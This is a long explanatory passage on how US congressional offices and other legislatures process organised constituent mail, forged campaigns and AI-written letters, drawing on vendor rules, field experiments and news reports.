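This makes batching much easier. Suppose 900 people send a representative a hospital association's message and 60 of them add a paragraph of their own. Software that groups emails by how much text they share may miss some of the 60, because their messages no longer match. The campaign number keeps all 900 together, and staff can find the 60 by checking which messages have text in the sender's own field. If the organiser has filled in the position, staff can tally the messages without reading them.

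Each vendor assigns its own campaign numbers, so two allied groups working on the same bill through different vendors get different ones, and staff must still notice that the campaigns belong together. Offices can also use a number to ignore the whole batch, including the 60 paragraphs, as critics warned in 2008.

### What nobody verifies

The interface confirms which company delivered a message and whether the postal address is in the district, but the House does not ask the person at that address whether he or she sent it.

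| What the office would like to know | Who answers for it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Which company delivered the message | The House | Application and vendor number |
| Whether the address is in the district | The vendor, then the correspondence system | Two address checks |
| Whether the name belongs with the address | The vendor | A "good faith effort" |
| Whether the person agreed to the message | The vendor | A promise not to submit names without authorisation |

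The original rules did not mention accuracy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Communicating With Congress Level of Service Standards (Advocacy Vendors)* (2015) added the "good faith effort" and a rule against duplicates. If the House complains of an unacceptable number of duplicates, the vendor has five business days to fix the problem, but the rules don't define what number is unacceptable. Under the agreement, a vendor promises only that it will not submit unauthorised names "to its knowledge", so it breaks no rule if it submits a client's list of forged supporters without reason to doubt it.

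### How the Senate differs

The Senate's separate service came later. The *congress forms* library sent House messages through the interface but used an automated web browser to fill in senators' forms. Companies apply to the Senate service with its own form, *Senate Communicating with Congress (SCWC)*, which includes a question about whether they already take part in the House's programme.

Most of the Senate's rules copy the House's, including the campaign number. But under the U.S. Senate's *Terms of Service for Senate Communicating with Congress Access for Vendors*, the ban on unauthorised names has no "to its knowledge" exception, and the system rejects messages with malformed email addresses. Vendors must pass the Senate's tests before sending anything. Any senator's office can also opt out, after which vendors have 24 hours to stop sending to it. The House's rules contain no opt-out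 procedure. Someone who writes to all three of their members from one advocacy page may therefore reach the representative and one senator through a data feed, and the other senator through a web form or not at all.

The two chambers also bought correspondence systems from the same few companies. As of 2016 the House had six approved suppliers and the Senate had four, and one of them, Leidos, had contracts with more than half of House offices in 2014, according to *Archiving Constituent Services Data of the U.S. Congress* (Emerling, Bibens and colleagues, 2017). The Senate allotted each office $400,000 for its system over six years, or $450,000 if the state had more than 8 million people. A senator from California, with nearly 40 million residents, thus got an eighth more than one from Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000.

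At a hearing in December 2025, Representative Stephanie Bice said nobody would call the House's systems cutting edge, and blamed a small market with little competition (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026). The House was already planning to replace the systems with more flexible tools built around a central store of data.

### Faxes, texts and telephones

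Filters and data feeds apply only to electronic mail, so a campaign can use another channel to get the staff's attention. In July 2015 the digital-rights group Fight for the Future campaigned against the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a bill to encourage companies to share data about computer attacks with the government. Opponents thought it would expand surveillance. The group joked that Congress was stuck in 1984 and invited people to write messages on a website or post them on Twitter with a set hashtag. Its computers turned the messages into faxes. The Guardian reported that the group used eight phone lines and sent each message to all 100 senators.

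The group put the total at more than 6 million faxes. If each message went to all 100 senators, that is about 60,000 messages, and 98 of every 100 faxes went to senators the writer could not vote for. Probably far fewer were delivered. Eight lines sending one page a minute can deliver 11,520 faxes a day, so 6 million would take about 17 months. Unless the group added many more lines, its total must include faxes still waiting to be sent. The Senate postponed the bill before its August break, then passed it in October, 74 to 21.

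Fight for the Future also sold a service for reaching Congress through web forms. It promised to deliver a message to a person's representative and both senators, given the person's name, street address, email address and ZIP code. The group counted 613,916 deliveries before closing the service.

Resistbot, which started in March 2017, let people fax Congress by text message. A user texted the word "resist" to a short number, gave a name and address, and typed a message, which the service faxed to the user's senators and later also to the representative. Unlike most organised faxes, the messages were often individualised, and they came from constituents. But they still arrived by fax, the channel that staff liked least and that some Senate offices had ignored altogether.

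Phone calls were harder to ignore. Around the start of February 2017, as the Senate considered President Donald Trump's first cabinet, it received about 1.5 million calls a day, or 15,000 per senator, Senator Charles Schumer's office estimated. At three minutes a call, each office would have needed about 94 people answering phones for eight hours a day, far more than an average senator's entire staff. Most callers must have heard a busy signal or reached a full voicemail box. Many called to oppose Betsy DeVos, the nominee for education secretary. Two Republicans, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, voted against her, and Murkowski mentioned the thousands of Alaskans who had contacted her. The Senate confirmed DeVos 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

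Organisers were only partly responsible for the messages in members' inboxes. Apps such as 5 Calls supplied phone numbers and scripts, but Harris (2019), in testimony to a House committee, attributed the messages to a high level of political stress among Americans.

The phones jammed again in early February 2025, when Elon Musk's cost-cutting team gained access to federal payment systems. Murkowski said the Senate was getting 1,600 calls a minute instead of the usual 40. Eight hours at that rate would have brought about 770,000 calls, half the daily figure from 2017, so the 2025 surge may not have been larger. In both years, an office's call tally depended mainly on how many calls its staff could answer.

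### Forged constituents in 2009 and 2017

In 2009, Bonner & Associates, the lobbying firm that had charged clients for each letter or call in the 1990s, was working for a coalition of coal and power companies. The House was about to vote on a climate bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. Tom Perriello, a Virginia Democrat, received forged letters opposing the bill on the letterhead of the local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and of Creciendo Juntos, a Hispanic community group in Charlottesville.

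The coal coalition eventually acknowledged 12 forged letters to Perriello and two Pennsylvania Democrats, Chris Carney and Kathy Dahlkemper. Bonner blamed a temporary employee. The coalition had learned of the forgeries shortly before the vote on 26 June, but the members did not hear until weeks after it. The bill passed 219 to 212, with Perriello in favour and the other two against. Nobody can show that the letters changed a vote, and both Pennsylvanians had coal interests in their districts to consider.

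The forger had put the twelve letters in the names of groups whose opinions a member would take seriously, so they could have influence despite being too few to register in any tally. Staff could have exposed any of the letters with one phone call to the group it named.

The forgeries of 2017, by contrast, each carried little weight but were produced in enormous numbers. The Federal Communications Commission had invited public comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. In May 2021 the New York attorney general, Letitia James, published *Fake Comments*, a report on her office's investigation, which found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of the fake comments, in favour of the rules, under invented names.

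Broadband companies had spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal. The campaign hired marketing firms called lead generators to recruit supporters with rewards such as gift cards. Instead the firms fabricated nearly all of the responses, using the names and addresses of real people who had not agreed to take part. The campaign produced more than 8.5 million fake comments to the commission and over half a million fake letters to Congress, an average of more than 900 letters for each member's office. It cost about 47 cents a message. James found no proof that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, but she concluded that they had ignored clear warning signs. Three of the lead generators paid $4.4 million in penalties.

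A residency check would not have stopped these letters or the fake telegrams of 1935, because both used the names and addresses of real people. The Communicating with Congress interface would have accepted the names, sorted them by district and delivered them under a campaign number. An office could have caught the fraud by writing to a few dozen of the supposed senders, as Bob Wise's staff did in 1995. But by 2017 many offices answered campaign mail with a standard email, which people who had never written might easily have mistaken for an unwanted newsletter.

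### The European Parliament, 2025

Members of the European Parliament publish their email addresses, and in 2025 their offices faced much the same problem that Congress had faced 25 years earlier. In 2022 the European Commission had proposed requiring messaging services to detect images of child sexual abuse. Critics called it "chat control" because the services would have had to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Denmark began chairing the governments' negotiations in July 2025 and revived the proposal, with a vote planned for 14 October.

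In August a Danish software engineer who gave only his first name, Joachim, put up a website called Fight Chat Control. Visitors chose a country, and the site wrote a protest email addressed to that country's members of the European Parliament and government representatives. Visitors then sent the email from their own accounts. Politico reported in October that the site had had more than 2.5 million visitors, and that members were receiving hundreds of these emails a day.

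The emails came from senders' own accounts, so offices could not identify them by a shared internet address, as American staff did with mail from an organiser's website. The text was easy to recognise, though many senders changed it. Members complained that the volume made other correspondence hard to find. Lena Düpont, a German conservative who speaks for her group on home affairs, did not consider such mass email a democratic dialogue. Many offices sent a standard reply stating the member's position, and recipients posted the replies online to compare them.

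The campaign's influence is hard to separate from other events that autumn. The Parliament had already adopted a position against indiscriminate scanning in 2023, so many of the emails went to people who agreed with them. The decision lay with the national governments. Germany announced in the week before the planned vote that it would not support the Danish text, and the vote did not take place. Denmark dropped compulsory scanning at the end of October, and the governments agreed on a version without it in November. Security researchers and messaging companies had been lobbying against the plan for three years, so the outcome would probably have been close even without the emails. But the emails did reach some governments that were still undecided, and the senders wanted only to block a proposal, as the bankers and the home-schoolers had.

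## What discounting got right and wrong

Most of the evidence on how congressional offices weigh mail comes from staff describing their own habits. In the 2005 survey, staff rated individualised messages far above form messages. This ranking is hard to check against voting records. A member who receives 5,000 letters for a bill and then votes for it may have supported it all along, and organisers tend to aim campaigns at members they think they can win over.

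Researchers can avoid the problem by running an experiment in which they choose at random which legislators receive messages. With enough legislators, those who receive messages and those who don't should be similar in party, district and earlier views, so the messages probably caused any large gap between their votes.

### Three emails and 22 phone calls

*Writing Your Representatives*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts two randomised trials of message campaigns aimed at legislators. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran both, the second with a colleague. In each, he worked with a coalition asking citizens to contact their state legislators about a bill, according to MSUToday (2023).

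In Bergan's first experiment, published in 2009, supporters of a bill emailed randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators. Those legislators received about three emails each, and their support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher than that of legislators who were not emailed. Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009) quotes Bergan's conclusion that the effect was "substantial". His paper did not specify what kind of text people sent, but the review suggests that most probably sent form letters.

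If so, three form emails achieved more than Washington staff usually credit to a whole campaign. But a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails are one for every thousand constituents. New Hampshire legislators also have no personal staff to sort their mail, so the experiment could not test what happens when an aide batches the messages and reports a number. The estimate is also imprecise, because even if the trial had covered all 400 members of the state's House, a simple comparison of two halves would have had a margin of error of about ten points either way.

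The second trial took place in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a bill requiring every public school to have an anti-bullying policy. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) sorted legislators by chamber, party, district, committee and past support for such bills, then randomly assigned them to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. The sorting was meant to give each group a similar mix of legislators.

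Real constituents made the calls, but they were heavily prompted. A consulting firm called them, told them about a Michigan student who had killed himself after an assault, and offered to connect them to their legislator for free. Those who agreed were told to give their name and urge support for the bill. Aides in Washington had complained about calls like these.

Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that additional calls had no further effect. The trial was too small to settle that point, and the group with a target of 65 calls showed a slightly weaker effect than the others. The effect also did not clearly depend on the legislator's characteristics. Of ten that Bergan and Cole tested, only being a Republican seemed to change it, and that result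 did not survive a correction for testing ten things at once.

This leaves room for error. By a rough calculation, if half of Michigan's 148 legislators had received calls and 92% of them had voted for the bill, against 80% of the rest, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 23 percentage points. A smaller control group would widen that range, while the adjustments for party and past votes would narrow it.

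Taken at face value, the Michigan result partly supports discounting mass messages. A legislator who has heard nothing about a bill learns from the first few calls that people in the district care how it turns out, and the sixtieth call adds little. Noticing that messages have arrived therefore matters more than counting them all. But the result is also evidence against ignoring a small campaign because it was organised, since all of these calls were organised.

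Other evidence on outside pressure is mixed. *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (Smith, 2015), by a former Missouri state senator, compared constituent pressure, lobbying and campaign contributions, and found that contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy outcomes. The pressure was not randomly assigned, though, so popular bills may attract more of it. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a 2024 paper on four experiments in two state legislatures found that visits from professional lobbyists had no significant effect on legislators' positions. The lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, but that is still more contact than three emails. The contrast is a reason to treat the 20-point figure with caution.

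### When more mail counts for less

Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, asked state legislators about message volume. He argued that a large number of messages is no longer the costly signal that earlier theories took it to be, since a group now pays about the same to generate 10,000 emails as 100. He expected legislators to judge messages by whether they trust the source.

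In Cluverius's survey, message volume had no effect on how legislators responded on prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones. He had worked for a company that sold advocacy software, where people believed that more emails were always better. In the Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’*, he said that a large volume "can sound like AstroTurf". He thought that legislators want to know how a policy affects the writer's life, and that messages explaining the policy were a waste of effort because legislators are surrounded by people who study policy.

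Cluverius's finding on obscure issues and the Michigan trial's result can both be right, even though Bergan described the trial's anti-bullying bill as one that the media had covered little. The trial compared some calls with none, while Cluverius compared larger volumes with smaller ones. Legislators may see 30 messages about an obscure bill as local concern and 3,000 as a campaign by a company with a mailing list. Cluverius also measured how legislators said they would respond, a weakness his study shares with the congressional surveys, whereas Bergan and Cole counted votes.

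### What offices know about their districts

Mail that shows what constituents think can also be useful to an office that never changes its vote because of it. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether legislators lacked knowledge of constituents' opinions. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, then sent the results for each district to a random half of the legislature. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

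If these legislators had already learned where their districts stood from letters, calls and conversations, the survey should have changed little, but the size of its effect is uncertain. In a 2014 reanalysis, Coppock concluded that it was nearly twice as large as first thought, because legislators had passed the information to like-minded colleagues. He withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (2017), after other researchers found an error in his code. His corrected estimate, which allows for such sharing, is that receiving the results cut votes for the bill by 25 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 62.5 points to a rise of 17.5.

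Legislators may also not want the information. Kalla (2018) ran a field experiment with state legislators and found that most did not care to learn about public opinion (*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*).

For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes tested how much senior congressional staff knew. In August 2016 they invited the chief of staff and legislative director in every office to take a survey, and received 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Democratic offices supplied 54% of the responses but employed only 43% of such staff. More than 80% of respondents said constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important in the advice they gave.

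The survey asked them to guess what percentage of people in their district or state would agree with each of five policies. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues compared the guesses with estimates of local opinion, mostly from a national survey of about 50,000 people.

| Policy | Estimated support across districts | How staff erred |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73% to 95% | 91% of staff guessed too low |
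| Limits on carbon dioxide | 50% to 82% | 78% guessed too low |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health law | 39% to 69% | Every Democrat guessed too low, nearly every Republican too high |
| Higher minimum wage | 57% to 90% | Nearly all Republicans guessed too low, Democrats by less |
| More spending on infrastructure | 72% to 86% | Nearly all Republicans guessed too low, Democrats by less |

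Staff guesses about district opinion ranged from 0% to 100%, far more extreme than opinion in the districts they worked for. The estimates of actual opinion also contain errors, and earlier checks had found an uncertainty of seven points, but 72% of staff missed by more than that on carbon dioxide. Experience did not make staff more accurate, and for the most part neither did the prospect of a close election. Republican staff who expected their member to win by only two points were still about 43 points off on background checks.

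These were prominent issues on which Congress had recently voted, so the offices must have had mail about them. In follow-up interviews with 18 of the respondents, staff said they often used the mail tally on a bill when recommending a vote, but few of the mail reports that LegBranch described included a tally. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues show that offices that received plenty of mail did not know their districts well. They did not measure how much mail each office had read, so they can't show that the mail misled anyone.

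### Whose letters staff believe

The same survey included an experiment on letters. Each respondent imagined a randomly chosen scenario in which the office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters for or against a bill, in either similar or different wording. The senders were employees of a large local company, members of a nonprofit citizens' group, or simply constituents.

When the writers were employees, 62% of staff said the letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34% for ordinary constituents and 29% for members of the citizens' group. More than a third of staff called the citizens' group's letters "not at all representative", while about 10% said the same of letters from ordinary constituents.

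Only 17 to 36 people saw each version, so each percentage could easily be off by 15 or 20 points. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues had not registered their hypotheses in advance, and staff were not significantly more likely to mention the employees' letters to the member. Still, the gap in perceived representativeness between employees and ordinary constituents is large enough to take seriously. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that big would appear by chance about 2% of the time.

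This result is odd for people who discount organised mail, because companies recruit their employees to write. A telecommunications lobbyist quoted in the paper said that such letters let a company tell a member that it had 3,500 workers in the district who cared about an issue. The wording of the letters varied at random, so the form-message discount can't explain why staff believed one organised group and not another. Staff may think that employees know more about a bill that affects their firm. They may also reason that a workforce includes people of every political view, while people join a citizens' group because they already agree with it. Even so, the workers who answer an employer's appeal aren't a fair sample of the district, and some may write because a manager asked.

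The experiment also varied the number of letters and how similar they were, which would have tested the discount on form messages directly. But the paper focuses on who sent the letters, and with about 100 respondents the other comparisons would have been weak.

### Is the mail skewed, or the discount?

One explanation for staff's errors is that the people who write differ from those who do not. Wyant's study of senators' mail on the draft raised this problem in 1941. Broockman and Ryan later found that citizens prefer to contact legislators of their own party. A Democratic office therefore hears mostly from Democrats, and a Republican office from Republicans, even when they represent similar places. This matches the errors on the Affordable Care Act, where staff on each side overestimated how much their constituents agreed with them. As staff act more on such mail, people on the other side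 have less reason to write.

The political skew among people who contact legislators can change direction. In an earlier study, state politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were, partly because conservatives were more likely to contact them. In the 2025 survey that Neblo presented to Congress, 25% of Democrats said they had contacted their member in the past year, compared with 19% of Republicans and 18% of independents.

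The other explanation is that discounting itself leads staff to overlook some people. Most people who contact Congress use easy digital channels, including online petitions, according to Neblo. Staff trust those messages least. Since the earliest polls, people with more education have been more likely to write. If form messages come disproportionately from people with less education, discounting affects them most. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite experiments in which municipal politicians gave less weight to people who seemed poor because they assumed those people knew less about the issue.

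Counting form messages would not necessarily correct the tally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a district supports a bill, but the office gets individualised messages from only 120 supporters and 200 opponents, which puts support at 38%. If campaigns on both sides bring in 600 form messages for the bill and 200 against, counting them raises that figure to 64%. If only the opponents organise and they send 600, counting them lowers it to 13%.

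| Who organises | Total for | Total against | Support if all count | Support without form messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, supporters more | 720 | 400 | 64% | 38% |
| Opponents only | 120 | 800 | 13% | 38% |

Counting form messages brings the tally close to the truth in the first case and makes it badly wrong in the second. Leaving them out gives the same wrong answer in both. An office can't tell which case it is in without a poll, and few House offices can afford to poll their districts regularly.

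The skew in who writes probably explains more of the misperception than the discounting of form messages does. Offices of both parties discount these messages, so discounting alone would not push Democratic and Republican staff in opposite directions on health care. Neither explains why staff in both parties underestimated support for background checks, which national polls had reported for years. Staff's own opinions predicted their errors better. Those who opposed a policy estimated public support for it 17 to 36 points lower than those who favored it, depending on the issue. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and citizens' groups were also less accurate, although this is only a correlation.

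Discounting therefore mainly harms individuals. In making its decision, the office may give no weight to someone who cared enough to join a campaign, whether or not a tally that included them would have been accurate.

### The case for counting form messages

The usual defence of form messages is that joining a campaign is an ordinary way to take part in politics. *Mowing Down the Grassroots* (Milyo, 2010) describes organised campaigns as "quintessential representative democracy in action", because they let like-minded people tell officials what they want and inform their fellow citizens. Voters likewise choose among candidates selected by parties, without having to explain their choice in their own words. Someone who signs a union's postcard may have thought about the bill as carefully as someone who writes a page.

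If offices disregarded organised participation, they would also have very little participation left to consider. The federal agencies that write detailed regulations must invite public comments, and large advocacy organisations mobilise almost all of the people who comment, as Judge-Lord's concluding chapter on these campaigns shows. People usually hear from an organisation they trust that a particular clause is about to come up for a vote, as the home-schoolers did in 1994, and the organisation usually suggests what to say.

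Milyo was arguing against state laws that make campaigns register and disclose their activities. His argument is a good defense of the freedom to send form messages, but it does not show how much weight an official should give them. Staff can accept his argument and still reply that the tally is a poor measure of opinion. Unlike an election, which counts nearly everyone who turns up once, on a known date, a mail tally counts whoever the best-funded list happened to reach, and some people several times. In an office with only a few aides to read the mail, time spent on identical messages is also time taken from someone who has described a problem the member could fix.

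The Congressional Management Foundation takes the staff's side. In *Advocacy organizations are focusing on ease and efficiency when lobbying Congress*, it praises a trade association with millions of members that trained 535 of them, one for each House district and Senate seat, to build relationships with their members of Congress. In 2019 the association did not send its usual nationwide request for emails. This approach makes sense for a lobby that wants influence, but it is a worse model of representation than the postcards because it replaces millions of people with 535 whom the association has chosen and coached.

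Staff are right to leave form messages out of estimates of district opinion, because a thousand of them can't show what share of the district supports a bill. But it would be fairer to report the number of messages with the organiser's name, since up to a thousand constituents cared enough to take a small action. The Communicating with Congress interface already supplies both the number and the name. Some Senate offices ignored form messages altogether in 2005, but doing so saves little time once software can sort them.

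### From state legislatures to Congress

Bergan expected constituents' messages to have less effect on prominent and partisan issues, and most of the votes that fill congressional inboxes are of this kind. State legislators outside such fights hear from few people. At one email per thousand constituents, the New Hampshire campaign would need to send a US House member about 760 emails, to an office that was already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. Aides would batch them, and the member might see only a line in the mail report.

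*Writing Your Representatives* uses a model to extend the state results to Congress. It scales them up by population, then doubles the number of messages because Congress attracts more attention. Its median estimate is that changing the outcome of one vote takes 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a likely range of 810,000 to 17 million for Congress. The calculation assumes that each message adds a little to the chance of success, but the Michigan trial found no sign that 65 calls did more than 22. If the first few messages have most of the effect, an average effect per message is misleading. The estimate is useful mainly for showing how much extrapolation is needed to apply the state experiments to Congress.

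Research on Congress indirectly supports the idea that campaigns matter. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* examines how public pressure affects the regulations that federal agencies write. Members of Congress were more likely to intervene when advocacy groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions that brought in more legislators succeeded more often. The campaigns had little detectable direct effect on the agencies. Groups may mobilise on issues that members already care about, so the campaigns may not have caused the interventions, but the pattern at least suggests that members notice organised pressure.

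Experiments in Congress are feasible. Scholars Strategy Network describes one that involved 191 members' offices and a group seeking meetings about an environmental bill. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite it as evidence that political donations help people get meetings. An advocacy group with a long enough mailing list could test mail the same way, by randomly choosing which offices receive form messages, individualised messages or none. Even with all 435 House members divided into two equal groups, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about nine points, so the trial would need a bill on which party did not already decide most votes.

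## AI-written mail and AI sorting, 2020 to 2026

By 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, had run a far larger mail experiment than Bergan's. They emailed more than 7,100 state legislators, nearly all of those in the United States, using fictitious constituents. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, wrote the rest. A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Kreps and Kriner wanted to know whether legislators would answer GPT-3's emails as readily as the students'.

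### The GPT-3 experiment

The researchers chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health, policing and taxes. Undergraduates connected with the Cornell Political Union wrote a left-wing and a right-wing letter on each. According to Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, GPT-3 then used these 12 letters as models to write 100 new ones for each issue and side, for a total of 1,200 different letters.

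To name the senders, the researchers combined common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census. They phoned about 30 offices in seven states to ask how much email the offices received, and decided to send one message every other day so that filters would not treat the messages as spam. A program then sent 32,398 letters, or four to five per legislator, alternating between student and GPT-3 letters.

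Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's. The gap is statistically significant but small. If each kind made up half of the total, GPT-3's 16,000 or so letters drew about 300 fewer replies than the students' did. The results varied by issue, as Kreps and Kriner explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*:

| Issue | Reply rate for GPT-3's letters, compared with the students' |
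|---|---|
| Gun control | Virtually the same |
| Health | Virtually the same |
| Education | Higher, but not significantly |
| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | About four percentage points lower |

With roughly 2,700 letters of each kind on each issue, chance could move a gap by two points either way, so the four-point gaps are probably real. Results described as "virtually the same" could still differ slightly. It is not clear why the issues differed. GPT-3 had particular trouble writing consistent right-wing letters about guns, yet its letters on gun control did about as well as the students'.

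### What the replies show about detection

The headline of Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) goes further than the evidence, because a reply is only an indirect sign of what an office believed. Legislators ignored 83% of the letters written by students, so silence usually had nothing to do with AI. If offices never answered a letter they recognised as GPT-3's and otherwise replied at the same rate as they did to students, they would have recognised about 11% of the GPT-3 letters. The real share could be lower, since some offices may have ignored a GPT-3 letter because it was dull.

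A reply does not show that the office was fooled. One GPT-3 letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father, and the legislator wrote back to ask whether the name was really Rebecca and to request a meeting. Another came from "Margaret", supposedly 15, whose friend had had an abortion, and a legislator thanked her warmly for supporting access to reproductive health care. Both responses count as replies, even though the first legislator questioned the sender's name. Staff can also send a stock answer without considering whether the sender exists.

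The students' letters also had invented senders, so a legislator who looked up the names would have rejected both kinds, and the gap in replies between them would have stayed the same. Some legislators later told the researchers that their districts were small enough for them to spot a fake from the name alone, and others had noticed that letters lacked local detail. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3's prose was nearly as good as the students' at getting a reply, but not how often offices recognise an invented constituent. Members of Congress represent far more people and would find it much harder to recognise a name.

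The design also deceived thousands of people who had not agreed to take part. University regulators gave it an extra review, and the researchers told some of the legislators afterwards. Asking permission first would have alerted the staff whose ordinary behaviour they wanted to observe. At five minutes a message, the emails would have taken about 2,700 hours of staff time, or a little over 20 minutes per legislator. They could also have misled some legislators, since about three real emails per legislator seem to have changed votes in New Hampshire. But each legislator in this study received fewer than one email per issue on average, and the researchers randomly chose which political side each email took, so the emails are unlikely to have changed a tally by much. Erickson (2023) wrongly told newspaper readers in *There Probably Needs to Be a Law* that AI had generated every letter.

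### Better models since 2020

Several of the flaws that gave away letters written by GPT-3 have since become less common. The letters could be bland, repetitive or factually wrong, and a careful reader could notice errors such as a father named Rebecca. Kreps and Kriner expected better training to make such errors rarer, and it has. A model in 2026 can easily keep a writer's name, sex and opinions consistent through a letter, and can look up the local hospital or factory before mentioning it. A June 2026 paper is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, although holding a conversation is a different task from writing one letter to a busy office.

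GPT-3 could already defeat one older safeguard, checking for repeated wording, because a language model can word each message differently at almost no cost. Only 6% of the comments that the Federal Communications Commission received on net neutrality in 2017 were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of all the comments, which made the fraud easy to notice. John Kaehny of Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, told Gothamist that a cheat could also take names from a voter or marketing database instead of inventing them. A lookup of the sender would then find a real person at a real address.

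Kreps was optimistic in 2023, arguing that the move from letters to email had been a bigger change than the move from template emails to GPT-3, and that institutions had adapted before. The move to email probably did change the volume of mail more. But offices adapted to template emails largely by recognising the template, and language models remove the shared wording that made this possible.

### Who is behind an AI-written message

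An office that suspects AI wrote a message still doesn't know whether a constituent is behind it. There are several possibilities:

| How the message came about | Real person? | Did that person agree to send it? |
|---|---|---|
| A constituent writes it with a chatbot's help | Yes | Yes |
| A campaign's software writes a version for each supporter | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody uses real people's names without asking | Yes | No |
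| Somebody invents the senders | No | No |

Only the last two are fraud, and the telegrams of 1935 showed that neither requires AI. The first two are honest, but they still change what a reader can learn from a letter.

In the earlier example of costly signals, which used invented numbers, 83% of the 60 letters about a bill came from people who cared about it. Suppose chatbots make writing easier, so that the share of concerned people who write doubles from 5% to 10%, and the share of everyone else who write rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. The office then gets 100 letters from people who care and 99 from people who don't. It hears from twice as many of the people it most wants to hear from, but it can trust each letter much less, because the chance that the writer cares has fallen to 50%.

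Campaign software has a bigger effect. In the same example, a one-click campaign brought in 2,180 form messages, 200 of them from people who care. Staff could easily separate the form messages from the 60 letters. If software words each form message differently, the office has 2,240 messages, and about 11% of the senders care. Staff can no longer pick out the 60 people who wrote their own letters, even though nobody has lied.

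### Chatbots in constituents' hands

In November 2026 Hollie Wickens, a senior caseworker for a British Labour MP, told the Guardian that about half the emails to the MP's office now involved some form of AI, up from only a few in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). The GMB, a union that represents MPs' staff, said that caseloads had doubled or more in some offices, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report.

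These figures are impressions from one office and from a union with a reason to publicise heavy workloads. Staff can count only the messages in which they notice AI, and they may mistake some long-winded human writing for a chatbot's. Counts made with AI detection software would tend to be too low. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites an analysis by Jaeho Lee of the research group Epoch AI, which found that detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors.

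Much of this British mail is casework, which is harder to discount than opinion mail. Wickens said AI had made the requests more complicated and slower to handle. Other public bodies described similar changes. An organisation of local government lawyers said most complaints had grown to ten times their former length, and the longest it knew of ran to about 200 pages. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees requests for official information, found that AI-written requests were often repetitive and sometimes included invented facts, which made it hard for staff to work out what the person wanted. Some letters cited foreign court cases that do not apply in Britain. Staff still had to read them because a genuine grievance might appear many pages in.

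Some of these letters come from people who would previously have given up. In *Drowning in slop*, Freedman (2026) argues that governments have long relied, often deliberately, on difficult procedures to keep the number of applicants down. Chatbots remove much of the difficulty. This clearly helps people wrongly refused a benefit, but it gives MPs' caseworkers more to read.

The researcher Chris Schmitz looked for the same pattern in 84 possible surges across 11 jurisdictions, including petitions to the German parliament, according to Сизов (2026) in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*. In most cases, applications were roughly flat until 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then rose faster and faster. Complaints to England's housing ombudsman, for example, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. Schmitz does not claim that AI caused the increases.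 Other things changed after 2022 too, and a collection of possible surges can't show how many services had none. But so many similar curves in different countries are hard to explain by local events alone.

### Campaigns that sell AI

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have had to sell a growing share of electric heat pumps and pay a fee on each gas appliance. The district's staff estimated that the rules would prevent almost 2,500 early deaths. The board usually receives a handful of public comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected them by seven votes to five.

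In a sponsored magazine article, Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the emails. He had hired CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about one in 25 responded. That rate is believable for a well-chosen list, so the total alone doesn't prove fraud. Klink did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas.

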